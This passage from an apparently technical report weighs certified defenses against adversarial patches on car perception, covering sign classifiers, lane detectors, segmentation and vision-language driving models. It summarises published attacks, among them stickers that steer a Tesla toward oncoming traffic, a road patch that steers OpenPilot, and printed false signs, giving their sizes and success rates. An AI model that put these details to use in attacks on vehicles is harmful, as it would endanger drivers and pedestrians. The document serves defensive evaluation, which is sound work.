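When more time is available, PatchCURE isn't always the better choice. PatchCleanser with fewer masks took 82.7 milliseconds and certified 55.1% of images. The PatchCURE version with 16-pixel bands and the split before the first layer took 117.2 milliseconds and certified 53.8%, though its clean accuracy was slightly higher (82.5% against 82.0%).

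Switching PatchCleanser to a smaller network speeds it up less than using fewer masks. With a ResNet-50, it processed 10.6 images per second, with 78.3% clean accuracy and 53.1% certified accuracy. With a vision transformer and fewer masks, it processed 12.5 images per second, and both clean and certified accuracy were higher.

All these times were measured on workstation graphics cards, and a vehicle's computer may be slower or be running other tasks. More recent measurements are scarce, apart from MRCert's 2.4 seconds per image.

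### When an attack slows the defense

The averages don't show how long an attacked sign can take. One run of the vision transformer needs about 17.6 billion arithmetic operations, and PatchCleanser needed 1,205 billion per clean image, or about 68 runs. The first round takes 36 runs. The other 32 suggest that the defense often has to check a label that differs from the majority even when there is no patch.

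A patch that makes many views disagree can force up to 666 runs, almost ten times the clean average. If the time grows in proportion, one reading would take about 4.5 seconds on the A4000. A car at 50 km/h travels 62 metres in that time and may pass the sign before the reading is finished. The label would still be correct on a certified sign, but the certificate does not limit how long the reading takes.

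Challenger masking, the variant that settles disagreements one pair at a time, needs at most 71 runs, about as many as PatchCleanser averages on clean ImageNet images. For a car, that limit may be worth the small loss in clean accuracy.

### More processors

Xiang and colleagues suggest evaluating the masked copies in parallel on several graphics cards. This suits double masking because the 36 first-round copies don't depend on one another, and once their labels are known, all the second-round copies can run together. With unlimited processors, a reading would take little more time than two runs of the network, or about 15 milliseconds on the A4000.

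Cutting PatchCleanser's processing time from 460.6 milliseconds to 33 would take at least 14 A4000 cards, even if the work divided perfectly and the car saw only one sign. The extra cards would leave the total arithmetic and energy use unchanged. At 30 frames per second, PatchCleanser would need about 36 trillion operations per second for that sign, compared with half a trillion for the undefended network.

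Extra processors speed up challenger masking much less than double masking, because each comparison depends on the winner of the previous one. Its 35 comparisons could take more than 260 milliseconds however many processors are available. Challenger masking is therefore preferable with one processor, and double masking with dozens.

### Fewer frames

Xiang and colleagues also propose running the defense on only some frames of a video. This is reasonable for road signs because a sign doesn't change as the car approaches. At 50 km/h, a car running PatchCleanser on the A4000 would get a reading every 6.4 metres, or four or five readings between 40 and 10 metres from the sign. At 100 km/h it would get about two. Early derandomized smoothing on the same card would give a reading every 34 metres at 50 km/h, so the car might get only one over the same stretch.

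The car must then wait for a defended reading before it acts on a sign. If it used the undefended network's labels for the frames in between, an attacker could fool that network instead. The car also needs to track each sign from frame to frame so that it matches a late reading to the right sign.

Skipping frames works only if the slowest reading is also fast enough. The 4.5-second reading would take the whole approach to the sign, so a design that relies on a few frames needs a firm limit on running time, such as the one challenger masking provides.

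### A decision for 10,000 sign crops

Suppose a developer with an A4000 GPU must choose between PatchCleanser with 36 masks and PatchCURE with the split after layer 9. Both use the same type of vision transformer, and the patch bound is 2%. If sign crops behaved like ImageNet images, the counts for 10,000 of them would be as follows.

| | No defense | PatchCleanser | PatchCURE |
|---|---|---|---|
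| Misread with no attack | 1,630 | 1,750 | 2,000 |
| Errors added by the defense | – | 120 | 370 |
| Read correctly, no guarantee | 8,370 | 2,140 | 3,330 |
| All signs without a guarantee | 10,000 | 3,890 | 5,330 |
| Signs with a guarantee | 0 | 6,110 | 4,670 |
| Average time per sign | 7.5 ms | 460.6 ms | 21.1 ms |

PatchCleanser adds 250 fewer errors and leaves 1,440 fewer signs without a guarantee, but each reading takes 22 times as long.

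The developer should also ask whether either defense reduces misreadings overall. Let $\Delta$ be the number of errors it adds and $C$ the number of signs with a guarantee. Assume the worst, that an attack always fools the undefended network and always succeeds on a sign without a guarantee. The first assumption is realistic for a strong digital attack, which reduced the undefended network to 0% on 1,000 ImageNet images in the PatchCleanser paper. If a share $a$ of the signs carries such a patch, the defense prevents more errors than it causes when

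$$a > \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + C}.$$

The threshold is 1.9% of all signs for PatchCleanser (120/6,230) and 7.3% for PatchCURE. Both would be somewhat lower in practice, because some signs without a guarantee would still be classified correctly under attack.

PatchCleanser is harder to justify on real sign data. At the rates Saxena and colleagues measured on German signs, it would add 550 errors per 10,000 signs and leave 4,000 signs without a guarantee. The share of signs that must carry a working patch for the defense to prevent as many misreadings as it causes rises to 8.4%. If only one sign in 10,000 carried a working patch, the defense would prevent 0.6 misreadings for every 550 it caused, so it would be worthwhile only if a misreading caused by an attacker did about 900 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

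An attacker can choose the sign and the wrong label, so each misreading may well do more harm than an ordinary error, but a factor of 900 is a lot to assume. Better training on masked signs would help more than a faster card. If the training cut the added errors from 550 to 50 with the same number of guarantees, the required factor would fall to about 80.

PatchCleanser is the better choice for a car that reads one sign at a time at city speeds and can wait half a second, provided the developer limits its worst-case computing time. PatchCURE is the only one of the two that can return a result within a single frame. No published count exists of how many German signs PatchCURE would certify, and its weak result on house numbers (33.8%) suggests that the developer should measure this before relying on it for speed limits.

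## Lane markings and whole road scenes

Cars also use cameras to find the painted lines on the road and steer between them. An attacker can interfere with this by putting something on the road surface. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes two such attacks on a Tesla in Autosteer, the mode that keeps the car in its lane.

In one attack, the researchers put patches around the real left-hand lane line to hide it from the car. The line disappeared from the car's display, but the researchers thought a driver would notice the patches. They concluded that the lane recognition was hard to disable, perhaps because Tesla had trained it on many broken and covered lines.

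A network that recognises broken lines so readily may also detect lines that aren't there. When the researchers added three small squares to a camera image, the network detected a lane with high confidence. They then put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection. The car treated them as a continuation of its right-hand line and drove toward the oncoming lane.

Tencent Keen Security Lab gives no sticker size, number of trials or success rate, so the test shows that the attack can work but not how often it does. According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla said the scenario was not "realistic" and expected the driver to take over if the car failed to recognise lanes.

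### A patch wider than the lane

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) aimed to steer a car to the edge of its lane before an attentive driver could react. They counted an attack as successful only if this happened within 2.5 seconds, an average driver's reaction time. The car had to move 0.735 m sideways on a highway or 0.285 m on a narrower local road.

The patch was 5.4 m wide and 24 to 36 m long, and looked like a dirty repair to the asphalt. It used only shades of grey and reproduced any lane lines it covered, and all its other marks were darker than those lines. The target was OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system that owners can install in more than 80 car models.

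| Test | Size of the patch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives with the patch added digitally | 5.4 × 24–36 m | Success in 97.5% to 100% of 80 scenarios, after about 0.9 seconds on average |
| Printed model road at 1:12 scale | Equivalent to 4.8 × 12 m | Steering command of 24.5° to the left, compared with 0.9° to the right without the patch |
| Driving simulator | 5.4 × 70 m | A collision in every run, with average maximum deviations of 0.76 m (highway) and 0.55 m (local road) |
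| Real Toyota Camry | No patch, false lane lines fed in by software | The car hit cardboard boxes in 10 of 10 runs |

No test combined a full-size printed patch with a moving car. The evidence is still strong, because the model road tests showed that a printed patch can bend the detected lane lines, and the Camry tests showed how a car responds to bent lines. The Camry's automatic emergency braking never activated in those tests.

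A single misread frame moves a car at 72 km/h by at most 0.3 mm, because OpenPilot can change the steering angle by only 0.25° every 10 milliseconds. Sato and colleagues therefore simulated how each steering error would change the next camera view, and optimised the patch over the whole sequence. Longer patches worked better because they affected the car's steering for longer. A 12 m patch succeeded in 66% of scenarios and a 36 m patch in all of them.

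They also tried five simple defenses, including JPEG compression, blurring and added noise. With the defenses at settings that did not harm ordinary driving, the attack still succeeded in at least 99% of scenarios.

### How much of the frame the patch fills

The patch's share of the frame depends on the camera. The earlier example used a 1920×1080 frame and a focal length $f$ of 1,663 pixels. If that camera is at a height $h$ of 1.2 m above a flat road, with the horizon halfway up the frame, a point on the road at distance $d$ appears $f h / d$ pixels below the horizon. A width $w$ at that distance spans $f w / d$ pixels, as before.

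Sato and colleagues started the car 7 m from the patch. At that distance, the near edge of a 36 m patch is 1,283 pixels wide and 285 pixels below the horizon, while the far edge is 209 pixels wide and 46 pixels below the horizon. The patch covers 8.6% of the frame, compared with the usual bounds of 1% to 3%. Shortening it to 24 m reduces this only to 8.4%, because the far end looks so small. The 36 m patch fills about 30% of the frame when the camera reaches its near edge.

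The patch's shape makes the mismatch worse. Even at 7 m, a square containing the patch would be 1,283 pixels wide, more than the height of the frame. Sato and colleagues also achieved a 93.8% success rate with eight separate pieces, each 1.8 × 7.2 m, which a certificate would have to treat as eight patches.

A larger bound would not solve the problem, for the same reason that no bound can include a poster over a whole sign. The patch covers both lines of the simulation's 3.6 m wide highway lane, and under a standard certificate, the attacker could repaint them to curve left. A useful guarantee would have to rule out such repainting, for example by requiring the original lines to stay visible, as they did in this attack.

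The Tesla stickers fit existing bounds much better. Sato and colleagues put their length at less than 5 m. In the example camera's image, a 2% square could contain a thin 5 m line of stickers at the edge of the lane until the car was about 7 m away.

### Why lane lines are harder to certify than signs

A sign classifier returns one label, so two masked copies of a sign image get either the same label or different ones. For each frame, OpenPilot's lane model returns 1,155 numbers, which describe the left line, the right line and the driving path at intervals of 1 m. The model will almost never return exactly the same numbers for two masked copies of a road image.

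Double masking could in theory allow for small differences between predicted lane lines, though this argument does not come from a published defense. Suppose that on the clean frame, every pair of masks gives a lane line within $\delta$ of the true one. Double masking would accept a first mask only if no second mask moves the line by more than $2\delta$.

A mask that hides the whole patch always passes, because every line it gives is within $\delta$ of the truth and so within $2\delta$ of the others. If another mask passes, the defense has also tried it together with the one that hides the patch. That pair gives a line within $\delta$ of the truth, and the accepted line is within $2\delta$ of that. The error is therefore at most

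$$2\delta + \delta = 3\delta.$$

On the local road, the car has 0.285 m to spare on each side. To keep the error below that, $\delta$ can be at most 9.5 cm for every pair of masks.

The masks make this very hard to achieve. For a 2% square patch and six masks along each axis, PatchCleanser's formulas give masks 490 pixels wide and 350 high on the example frame. Lane lines converge toward the horizon, so most of their length fits into a small part of the picture. If the car is in the middle of a 3.6 m lane, one mask hides the right-hand line from about 8 m ahead to the horizon, and another hides the left-hand line over the same distance. With both masks in place, the model must predict the lane from the few metres of paint nearest the car and whatever is visible beside the road, so it may be unable to tell a straight road from one that bends 20 m ahead.

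OpenPilot's lane model is also difficult to certify because it passes 512 internal values from each frame to the next, which helps keep the lines steady. If a patch has already influenced those values, hiding it in the current frame does not remove its effect. A proof for this model would have to mask the patch in all the earlier frames that still matter, or limit what the model can carry forward.

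Even a valid proof for each frame might not show that the car will stay on its path. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) compares four types of lane detector under three physical attacks. The type that looked most robust by conventional scores, which compare detected lines with labelled ones, was the least robust when the detector steered a car. Certified accuracy for lane points could rank defenses in the wrong order for the same reason. A better guarantee would bound how far the car can leave its path over a sequence of frames. The steering limit might help, because an attacker gains nothing from an occasional bad frame.

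### What exists for lane detection

No published patch certificate appears to cover lane detectors. The 2023 survey by Xiang and colleagues lists the dirty road patch among the threats to autonomous vehicles, but every certified defense it includes is for classification, object detection or segmentation. A newer or little-known certificate may exist.

*Certified Control* (2021) describes a "certificate" for lane lines, but uses the word in another sense. The car's perception system sends a separate checker the camera frame, the proposed lines and the information needed to convert the frame to a view from above. The checker accepts the lines only if they have a plausible shape (for instance, if they are parallel) and match markings in the image.

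This check might catch a dirty road patch, which leaves the painted lines in place but makes the network detect lines elsewhere. It would be less likely to catch stickers that look like a real line, since the detected line would match something in the picture. The check gives evidence for one output at a time and does not prove that every possible patch would fail.

### Certifying every pixel of a scene

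A segmentation model labels each pixel of an image, for example as road, pavement or car, so it offers another way to find the edge of the road. Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, introduced Demasked Smoothing, which they believed to be the first certified patch defense for such models. To recover the labels, it works as follows:

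1. Make several copies of the image, each with a different part hidden.
2. Fill in the hidden part of each copy using an image-completion model that sees only the visible part.
3. Run the segmentation model on every completed copy.
4. Give each pixel the label that most of the copies gave it.

The filling step lets the defense use an ordinary segmentation model without retraining it to handle blank areas. The proof still holds with this step because, if a copy's hidden part includes the whole patch, the completion model receives none of the patch's pixels, and the completed picture is the same as it would have been without the attack.

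The method counts votes as in derandomized smoothing, but separately for each pixel. This also works for pixels under the patch, because the copies of the image that hide the patch still yield labels for the road that the completion model has drawn there.

For detection, the defense hides smaller areas and fills them in. It raises an alarm at any pixel whose label in the original image differs from its label in a filled-in copy, so an attacker may be able to cover the road edge with alarms.

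On ADE20K, a general collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, Yatsura and colleagues certified an average of 63% of pixels for detection against a patch covering 1% of the image. For recovery, they certified 46% against a 0.5% patch. In the example camera, a 0.5% square is 102 pixels wide and spans about 43 cm of road at a distance of 7 m. The dirty road patch covers 17 times as much of the frame as this square. Xiang and colleagues rate the Yatsura defense's robustness and clean performance as low and its computational demands as large.

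### From certified pixels to a road edge

An average over pixels gives little information about a thin object. Two lane lines, each 10 cm wide and visible from the bottom of the picture to a distance of 43 m, cover only about 1.2% of the example frame. A defense could certify 98% of the pixels in a road scene, largely sky and asphalt, without certifying any part of either line.

The uncertified pixels probably cluster near boundaries, which are the worst places for them. There, the completion model has to predict where the hidden edge runs, and a small difference between copies changes the label. The middle of a wide road is much easier to fill in.

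Recovery certificates can still help locate an edge if certified pixels lie close to it on both sides. Suppose that in one row of the image, the last certified road pixel and the first certified pavement pixel are 10 pixels apart. If both labels are correct and the true edge crosses that row only once, the edge must lie between them. At 20 m, the 0.285 m of room on a local road corresponds to 24 pixels, so a 10-pixel gap would be narrow enough.

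An assessor should therefore measure the width of the uncertified gap along the road edge, at the distances that matter for steering. The 46% figure doesn't measure this because it is an average over whole images from ADE20K, which is not a driving dataset.

### Several labels for one scene

Some systems only need to identify which kinds of object are in view. Jacob and colleagues designed PatchDEMUX, the class-by-class version of double masking, for this task. Each run of the network covers all the classes, so 80 classes take hardly more computing time than one.

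The table gives average precision for a patch covering 2% of the image. PASCAL VOC is another collection of everyday photographs.

| Dataset | Classes | Undefended | Defended, no attack | Certified lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 80 | 91.1% | 85.3% | 44.9% |
| PASCAL VOC | 20 | 96.1% | 92.6% | 56.0% |

The certified figures use the fact that one patch can't be in two places. Suppose a street scene contains a cyclist, a truck and a traffic light, and none of the three passes the two-mask check. If we count each class separately, we have to allow for the attacker hiding all three. But if the cyclist and the truck are vulnerable only to a patch at the lower left, and the traffic light only to one near the top, one patch can hide at most two of them.

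To turn this into a bound, let $v_k(r)$ be 1 if a patch at position $r$ might hide class $k$, and 0 otherwise. The number of classes that the attacker can hide is at most

$$\max_r \sum_k v_k(r).$$

In the example this number is two, so the defense will report at least one of the three objects. On MS-COCO, this method raised the certified lower bound from 41.8% to 44.9%. However, it doesn't identify which object will remain, so a car that still detects the truck may miss the cyclist.

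The guarantee also weakens when the system must report most of the objects in a scene. With settings that guarantee the system reports 75% of the objects in MS-COCO, Jacob and colleagues could prove only that at least 26.4% of the reported labels would be correct. With settings that guarantee half of the objects, the figure was 56.0%. PatchDEMUX also doesn't locate objects, so a car could use it to detect a pedestrian somewhere in the scene but not to determine whether the pedestrian is in its lane.

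### Objects that a patch tries to hide

An object detector gives the positions of objects, but a patch can make it miss an object completely. If it misses a stop sign, a certified classifier has no crop of the sign to classify. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) addresses these hiding attacks by masking the image without knowing the patch's size, shape or position.

A defense can remove a patch of any size by hiding everything on one side of a vertical line through the image, as long as the patch lies entirely on that side. A detector can then find any object that remains visible on the other side. ObjectSeeker's certification procedure determines whether the defense will detect a particular object under every attack the threat model allows.

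The evaluator still needs to state which patches the threat model includes, even though the masks don't depend on patch size. The survey reports a loss in clean performance of about 1% and rates the robustness as medium to high, but the defense needs a lot of computation. The certificate covers patches that hide objects, but not patches that create false ones. Even when it guarantees that the detector finds a sign, it doesn't determine the edges of the crop that the detector sends to the classifier.

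### Driving models that combine vision and language

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes camera images and text and can describe a scene, explain a decision or choose an action. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) compares patch attacks on three such systems, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA driving simulator. It notes that a patch can distort how the model interprets the scene as well as a single object, and so lead to an unsafe action.

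*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested printed patches on two small vehicles on a model track. Each vehicle drove three routes, each route three times with an attack and three times without. In the attacked runs, one vehicle ignored a stop sign and the other crashed into an obstacle vehicle that carried the patch. The vehicles completed only 13 of the 18 runs without an attack (72%), so individual failures in the attacked runs are weak evidence of the patches' effect.

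None of the certificates for classifiers, segmentation models or object detectors covers these systems as they stand. Given two masked copies of a scene, a system may produce differently worded answers that mean the same thing, or similar answers that lead to different steering. The three models in the CARLA comparison also differ in design, so a proof for one may not apply to another.

A developer could apply double masking by restricting the model to a short list of actions, such as "stop", "continue" and "slow down". The proof also requires the model to give the same answer whenever it receives the same masked image and text. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the developer would have to turn that off. Any memory of earlier frames would raise the same problem as in lane detection.

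The proof would then guarantee the chosen action on scenes that pass the two-mask check, but the vehicle would have to run the whole model at least 36 times per decision. If each run took a tenth of a second, the first round alone would take 3.6 seconds on one processor. A car at 50 km/h would travel 50 metres in that time.

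## How the certified attacker compares with attackers on real roads

A certificate covers an attacker who knows the model's weights and can set every pixel in one small region. Someone who wants to fool passing cars is more likely to have a printer and no access to the cars' software. Wang and colleagues tried published attacks on four commercially available cars to measure how successful such a person might be.

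### Thirty attacks on commercial cars

All the tests used hiding attacks, which try to stop a car from detecting a real sign. Car makers keep their software secret, so Wang and colleagues computed each pattern against a public object detector and hoped it would also fool the car. They used two surrogate detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and three attacks: a version of RP2 for object detectors, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None of the attacks had public code, so the team rebuilt them after consulting the original researchers.

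The four cars were from model years 2023 and 2024. Wang and colleagues name five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but don't say which four they tested. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed limit signs, including one that could recognise both. Attacking each of these five functions with six patterns gave 30 combinations.

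On sunny afternoons, the team drove each car at 5 mph toward a sign on the roof of a parking structure, starting about 50 m away. They ran each combination three times and watched the car's display. An attack succeeded if the display didn't show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. Every car displayed every clean sign.

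In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed in all three runs. The other two, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLO v5, succeeded in all three runs against the stop-sign function of the car that could recognise both types of sign. Both attacks failed against that function when the team computed them on the other surrogate. FTE failed in all ten of its combinations, although its inventors had reported that it fooled an unnamed commercial car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for patterns computed on one model and tested on another.

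The 6.7% is an average over patterns, but an attacker needs only one that works. Anyone who can rent the target car can try all six and keep the best. Counting only the best pattern, one of the five functions was vulnerable, and it failed every time.

Three runs are also few, since an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail all three in about 6% of such tests. Wang and colleagues think more runs would have changed little, because the car has many chances to detect the sign on each approach. They also estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because it counts all sales of five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four.

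### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues found a possible reason for the failures. They showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory on every run until they had passed that place.

With such a memory, a hiding attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once. Suppose the car has $m$ chances to store a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability $f$, independently of the others. The chances of success are then

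$$\text{hiding: } f^m \qquad\qquad \text{appearing: } 1 - (1 - f)^m.$$

With five chances and $f = 0.5$, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and appearing 97%.

Wang and colleagues used a version of these formulas to reassess the published attacks. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, RP2 hid a printed stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average. It worked in every frame from 25 to 30 m away but in only 10% from 5 to 10 m, so a car that stores the signs it detects would probably have stored this one. RP2's estimated success rate against such a car is 6.6%. For SIB, the estimate is 45.1% for hiding a sign and 87.6% for making a false one appear.

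However, memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed. The one car without memory resisted all six patterns, and the car that failed to show the stop sign had memory.

The low speed probably made hiding the sign harder than it would be in traffic. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m at 5 mph, but only about three seconds at 35 mph. If a car needs one second to store a sign and a sticker has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, the formula gives the attack a 10% chance of success at the lower speed and 73% at the higher one. Motion blur could help or hinder the attack, so a safety case should include tests at normal speed.

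### Certifying some of ten frames

Suppose a car examines ten frames as it approaches a stop sign and stores any sign it detects in at least one of them. A sticker hides the real sign in 90% of frames. Elsewhere, the car mistakes a printed object for a sign in 10% of frames. Assume for now that the frames are independent.

Now let a certificate cover some of the frames. For the real sign, it proves that the car will detect the sign and read it correctly despite any patch within the bound. For the printed object, it proves that no such patch can make a false sign appear. The two attacks then succeed at these rates:

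| Certified frames | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 65% |
| 1 | 0% | 61% |
| 5 | 0% | 41% |
| 9 | 0% | 10% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

One certified frame is enough to defeat the hiding attack, but all ten must be certified to rule out the appearing attack. If the attacker can fool the car in every uncertified frame, the appearing attack always succeeds when even one frame is uncertified.

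Both certificates have to cover the detector as well as the sign classifier. A real car may also need several good frames before it stores a sign. The tests showed that one second (20 frames for a typical camera) was enough, but they did not show whether one frame would be.

A car maker can balance protection against the two attacks by having the car accept a sign only if it detects the sign in at least $k$ of $n$ frames. The certificates then rule out hiding if they cover at least $k$ frames, and rule out appearing if they cover at least $n - k + 1$. With $n = 10$ and $k = 6$, the car needs six certified frames against hiding and five against appearing, compared with one and ten when $k = 1$.

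When a sticker changes one sign into another, Wang and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces the stored one. If it doesn't, the car keeps its first reading, taken from furthest away, and a certified frame close to the sign comes too late to change it. If it does, the car uses the last reading it takes before passing a speed limit sign.

The frames are not independent, because they all show the same sticker from slightly different distances. In an extreme case, the sticker might hide the sign in all ten frames on sunny days and in none on cloudy days. If 90% of days are sunny, the hiding attack succeeds 90% of the time, rather than the 35% expected if the frames were independent.

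Certified frames tend to cluster for the same reason. With mask-aware training, PatchCleanser certified 60% of German test signs. If ten frames of a sign were independent, 99.99% of approaches would include at least one certified frame, but if all ten always passed or failed together, only 60% would. The figure for speed limit signs is probably closer to 60%, because the digits fill the same share of the crop as the car gets closer, and the same masks hide them. An assessor should therefore record whole approaches on video and count the approaches that have enough certified frames.

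### Where the two attackers differ

| | Attacker in the proof | Attacker on a road |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Has the weights and knows the defense | Usually has neither, but can rent the same car |
| Colours | Any value for every pixel | Whatever the printer and the light allow |
| Timing | A new patch for each image | One printed pattern for the whole approach |
| Area | One region within the patch bound | Several stickers, a full-size poster or a cover |
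| Other methods | None | Removing the sign, projecting light, adding a false sign |

The difference in timing can matter a great deal, because a printed sticker stays the same as the car approaches. RP2's pattern worked well at a distance but badly up close, while the attacker assumed in a proof could switch patterns along the way. A sign without a certificate may therefore still be safe from an attacker who has to print a sticker.

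On the other hand, the proof assumes that the attacker changes only one small region, and a real attacker doesn't have to stay within it. A person can cover a certified stop sign with a bin bag without knowing anything about neural networks. A driver might notice the covered sign, but a driverless car would need some other way to know it was there.

A less obvious way around the limit is to project light onto the sign. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider attacks that include patterns projected onto a stop sign. A projection over the whole sign changes pixels all over the crop, so no small patch bound covers it. The attacker can also switch it off afterwards, leaving no sticker to find.

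Certified accuracy is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often a car will read signs correctly when real people attack them. It could be a lower limit only if every attack stayed within the patch bound and the signs resembled those in the test.

### Printed objects that cars read as signs

Some attackers never touch a real sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to create designs that look like logos or street art to people but like traffic signs to a detector. Someone could print one on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van.

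The team tested the attack, DiffSign, on the sign recognition systems of two commercial cars. They targeted a 5 km/h speed limit sign and a "Children Crossing" sign. They placed the printed objects in front of the car or to the side and drove past ten times for each scenario, clearing the car's memory between runs. The display showed the false sign in 97% of runs.

This is far above the 6.7% for hiding attacks, and a memory that needs only one detection may explain part of the difference. But the attacks and signs were different, and the cars may have been too. Light also mattered in a separate test with an open-source detector, where a false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames on a sunny day and 47.8% at night.

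Ma and colleagues asked 121 participants whether pictures contained a real sign, and 21% said yes for DiffSign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Another experiment suggests this is because people rely mostly on the word, while the detector relies more on shape and colour. When the team left the text out of a stop-sign design, only 19% of participants recognised it as a stop sign, but the detector still did in 82% of images.

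A certified sign classifier doesn't protect against the false sign, because its proof starts from a clean crop of a real sign, and the false sign fills the whole crop. If the object still looks like a speed limit sign under every mask, PatchCleanser returns the false speed limit. A defense would have to certify that the detector finds no sign in that part of the scene, and ObjectSeeker doesn't certify this.

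### Patches on a test car and in recorded video

Newer experiments show how physical conditions limit a printed patch. D'Urso and colleagues made their patches with an image generator, starting from pictures such as a peacock, a dog and a bear. At 0.30 m, the small patches lowered a detector's confidence in "stop" by 0.13 to 0.22, while plain squares of the same size had almost no effect, so the pattern mattered. At 0.60 m, a large black square lowered confidence by 0.15, more than any of the large optimised patches.

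Even the largest average drop, 0.36, left the confidence at about 0.42. Wu and colleagues count a confidence of 0.3 or above as a detection, so the detector would still have reported the stop sign on average. The test car and the sign both stood still, so the experiment doesn't show whether a moving car would have missed the sign or stopped late.

Attacks applied digitally rather than in print have much larger effects. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the pixels over the vehicle ahead in recorded driving videos and measured how much OpenPilot's estimate of the distance to that vehicle changed. For vehicles within 20 m, the strongest attack caused an average error of 34.45 m, compared with 0.30 m for random noise. Beyond 20 m, the same attack caused errors of about 8 m.

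This attacker could compute new pixels for every frame, as the attacker in a proof can, while a sticker on a bumper stays the same. The attack also used more area than most certificates allow. In the example camera used for signs and lanes, a vehicle 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high fills about 3.6% of the frame at a distance of 10 m. The 34.45 m result therefore shows how sensitive the model is rather than what an attacker could achieve with a printed patch.

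### Redesigning the signs

The alternatives to certification address different attackers, and most have only been tested against particular attacks. One alternative is to change the signs. Shua and colleagues searched for symbols and colours that would help a classifier tell signs apart under attack. They used seven types of warning and prohibition sign, and also trained the classifier on attacked images. The strongest attack they found placed four square stickers on a sign, together covering about 5% of the image.

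The classifier labelled 67.5% of attacked images correctly with standard signs and 83.9% with redesigned signs. Its accuracy on clean images also rose, from 95.8% to 97.1%. In a study with 108 participants, people identified the redesigned signs with 93% average accuracy, compared with 94% for the standard ones, though everyone saw a legend first.

Patch certificates for a single square don't cover four separate stickers, so in this respect the redesign addresses a more realistic attacker. But the evidence for it is weaker, because all the attacks were digital and a better attack might lower the 83.9%. The redesign also does nothing about posters or missing signs, and to adopt it, a country would have to change its standard and replace its signs.

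The two approaches could work well together. If each speed limit also had its own colour or a pattern repeated around the border, a PatchCleanser mask could no longer hide everything that distinguishes one limit from another. This remains untested, because Shua and colleagues didn't include speed limits or measure certified accuracy.

### Maps and repeated looks

A map can help with attacks that no image classifier can handle. If the map lists a stop sign at a junction, the car can slow down even if someone has removed the sign or covered it with a poster. The car can also use the map to reject a 5 km/h limit on a motorway. This requires an up-to-date map and an accurate position, and the car still has to rely on the camera for temporary signs.

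Car makers don't seem to rely on this much. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that sign recognition uses anything except the camera in 12 of the 13 leading brands that offer it in the United States. A map can't explain the failed attacks in their tests either, because no map would list a temporary sign on a car park roof.

Checking several frames or cameras protects against errors that come and go. *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2025) combines mid-range and long-range camera views, several image filters, and voting over successive frames. Attacks succeeded 18.2% of the time against the full system, compared with 37.4% against the baseline. The 18.2% figure covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the voting contributed.

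Voting should help most with glare, raindrops or a pattern that works only at some distances. It won't help against a sticker that fools the classifier from every distance. A second camera has the same weakness if its images go through the same model.

### Filters and random detectors

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that cleans an image before it reaches the classifier. The filter compares small windows of the image with their neighbours and removes some detail from those with unusual statistics. It works with any classifier and needs no retraining.

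In tests on ImageNet images, an attack reduced a vision transformer's accuracy to 0%, and the PatchBlock filter restored it to 77.9%. For a ResNet-50 under attack, the filter raised accuracy from 3.0% to 68.65%. It took about 0.07 seconds per image on a laptop and 0.32 seconds on a small embedded computer. The filter runs on the main processor, which leaves the graphics processor free for the classifier.

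These scores are higher than the 62.1% that PatchCleanser certified with a 2% patch, but they come from attacks that didn't try to get around the filter. PatchBlock's comparison table lists Local Gradient Smoothing at 53.86%, although Chiang and colleagues had already reduced that defense to 14% or less by adapting their attack to it. An attacker who knew about PatchBlock could look for a patch whose statistics resemble those of the rest of the sign. Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that such an attack may reduce the protection, but they don't report testing one.

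Natural-looking patches may be especially hard to filter. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares 11 defenses against 13 attacks. It attributes this difficulty to how the patches' appearance is distributed rather than to their fine detail, the common explanation. Training on a wider range of patches raised the average precision of existing defenses by 15 points.

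AdROD, the defense by Wu and colleagues, tries to keep the attacker from knowing which detector is running. For each frame, it makes small random changes to the weights of a standard detector to create an ensemble of, for example, ten versions. It gives each version a differently altered copy of the image and combines their detections. The attacker may know the whole design except for the random numbers.

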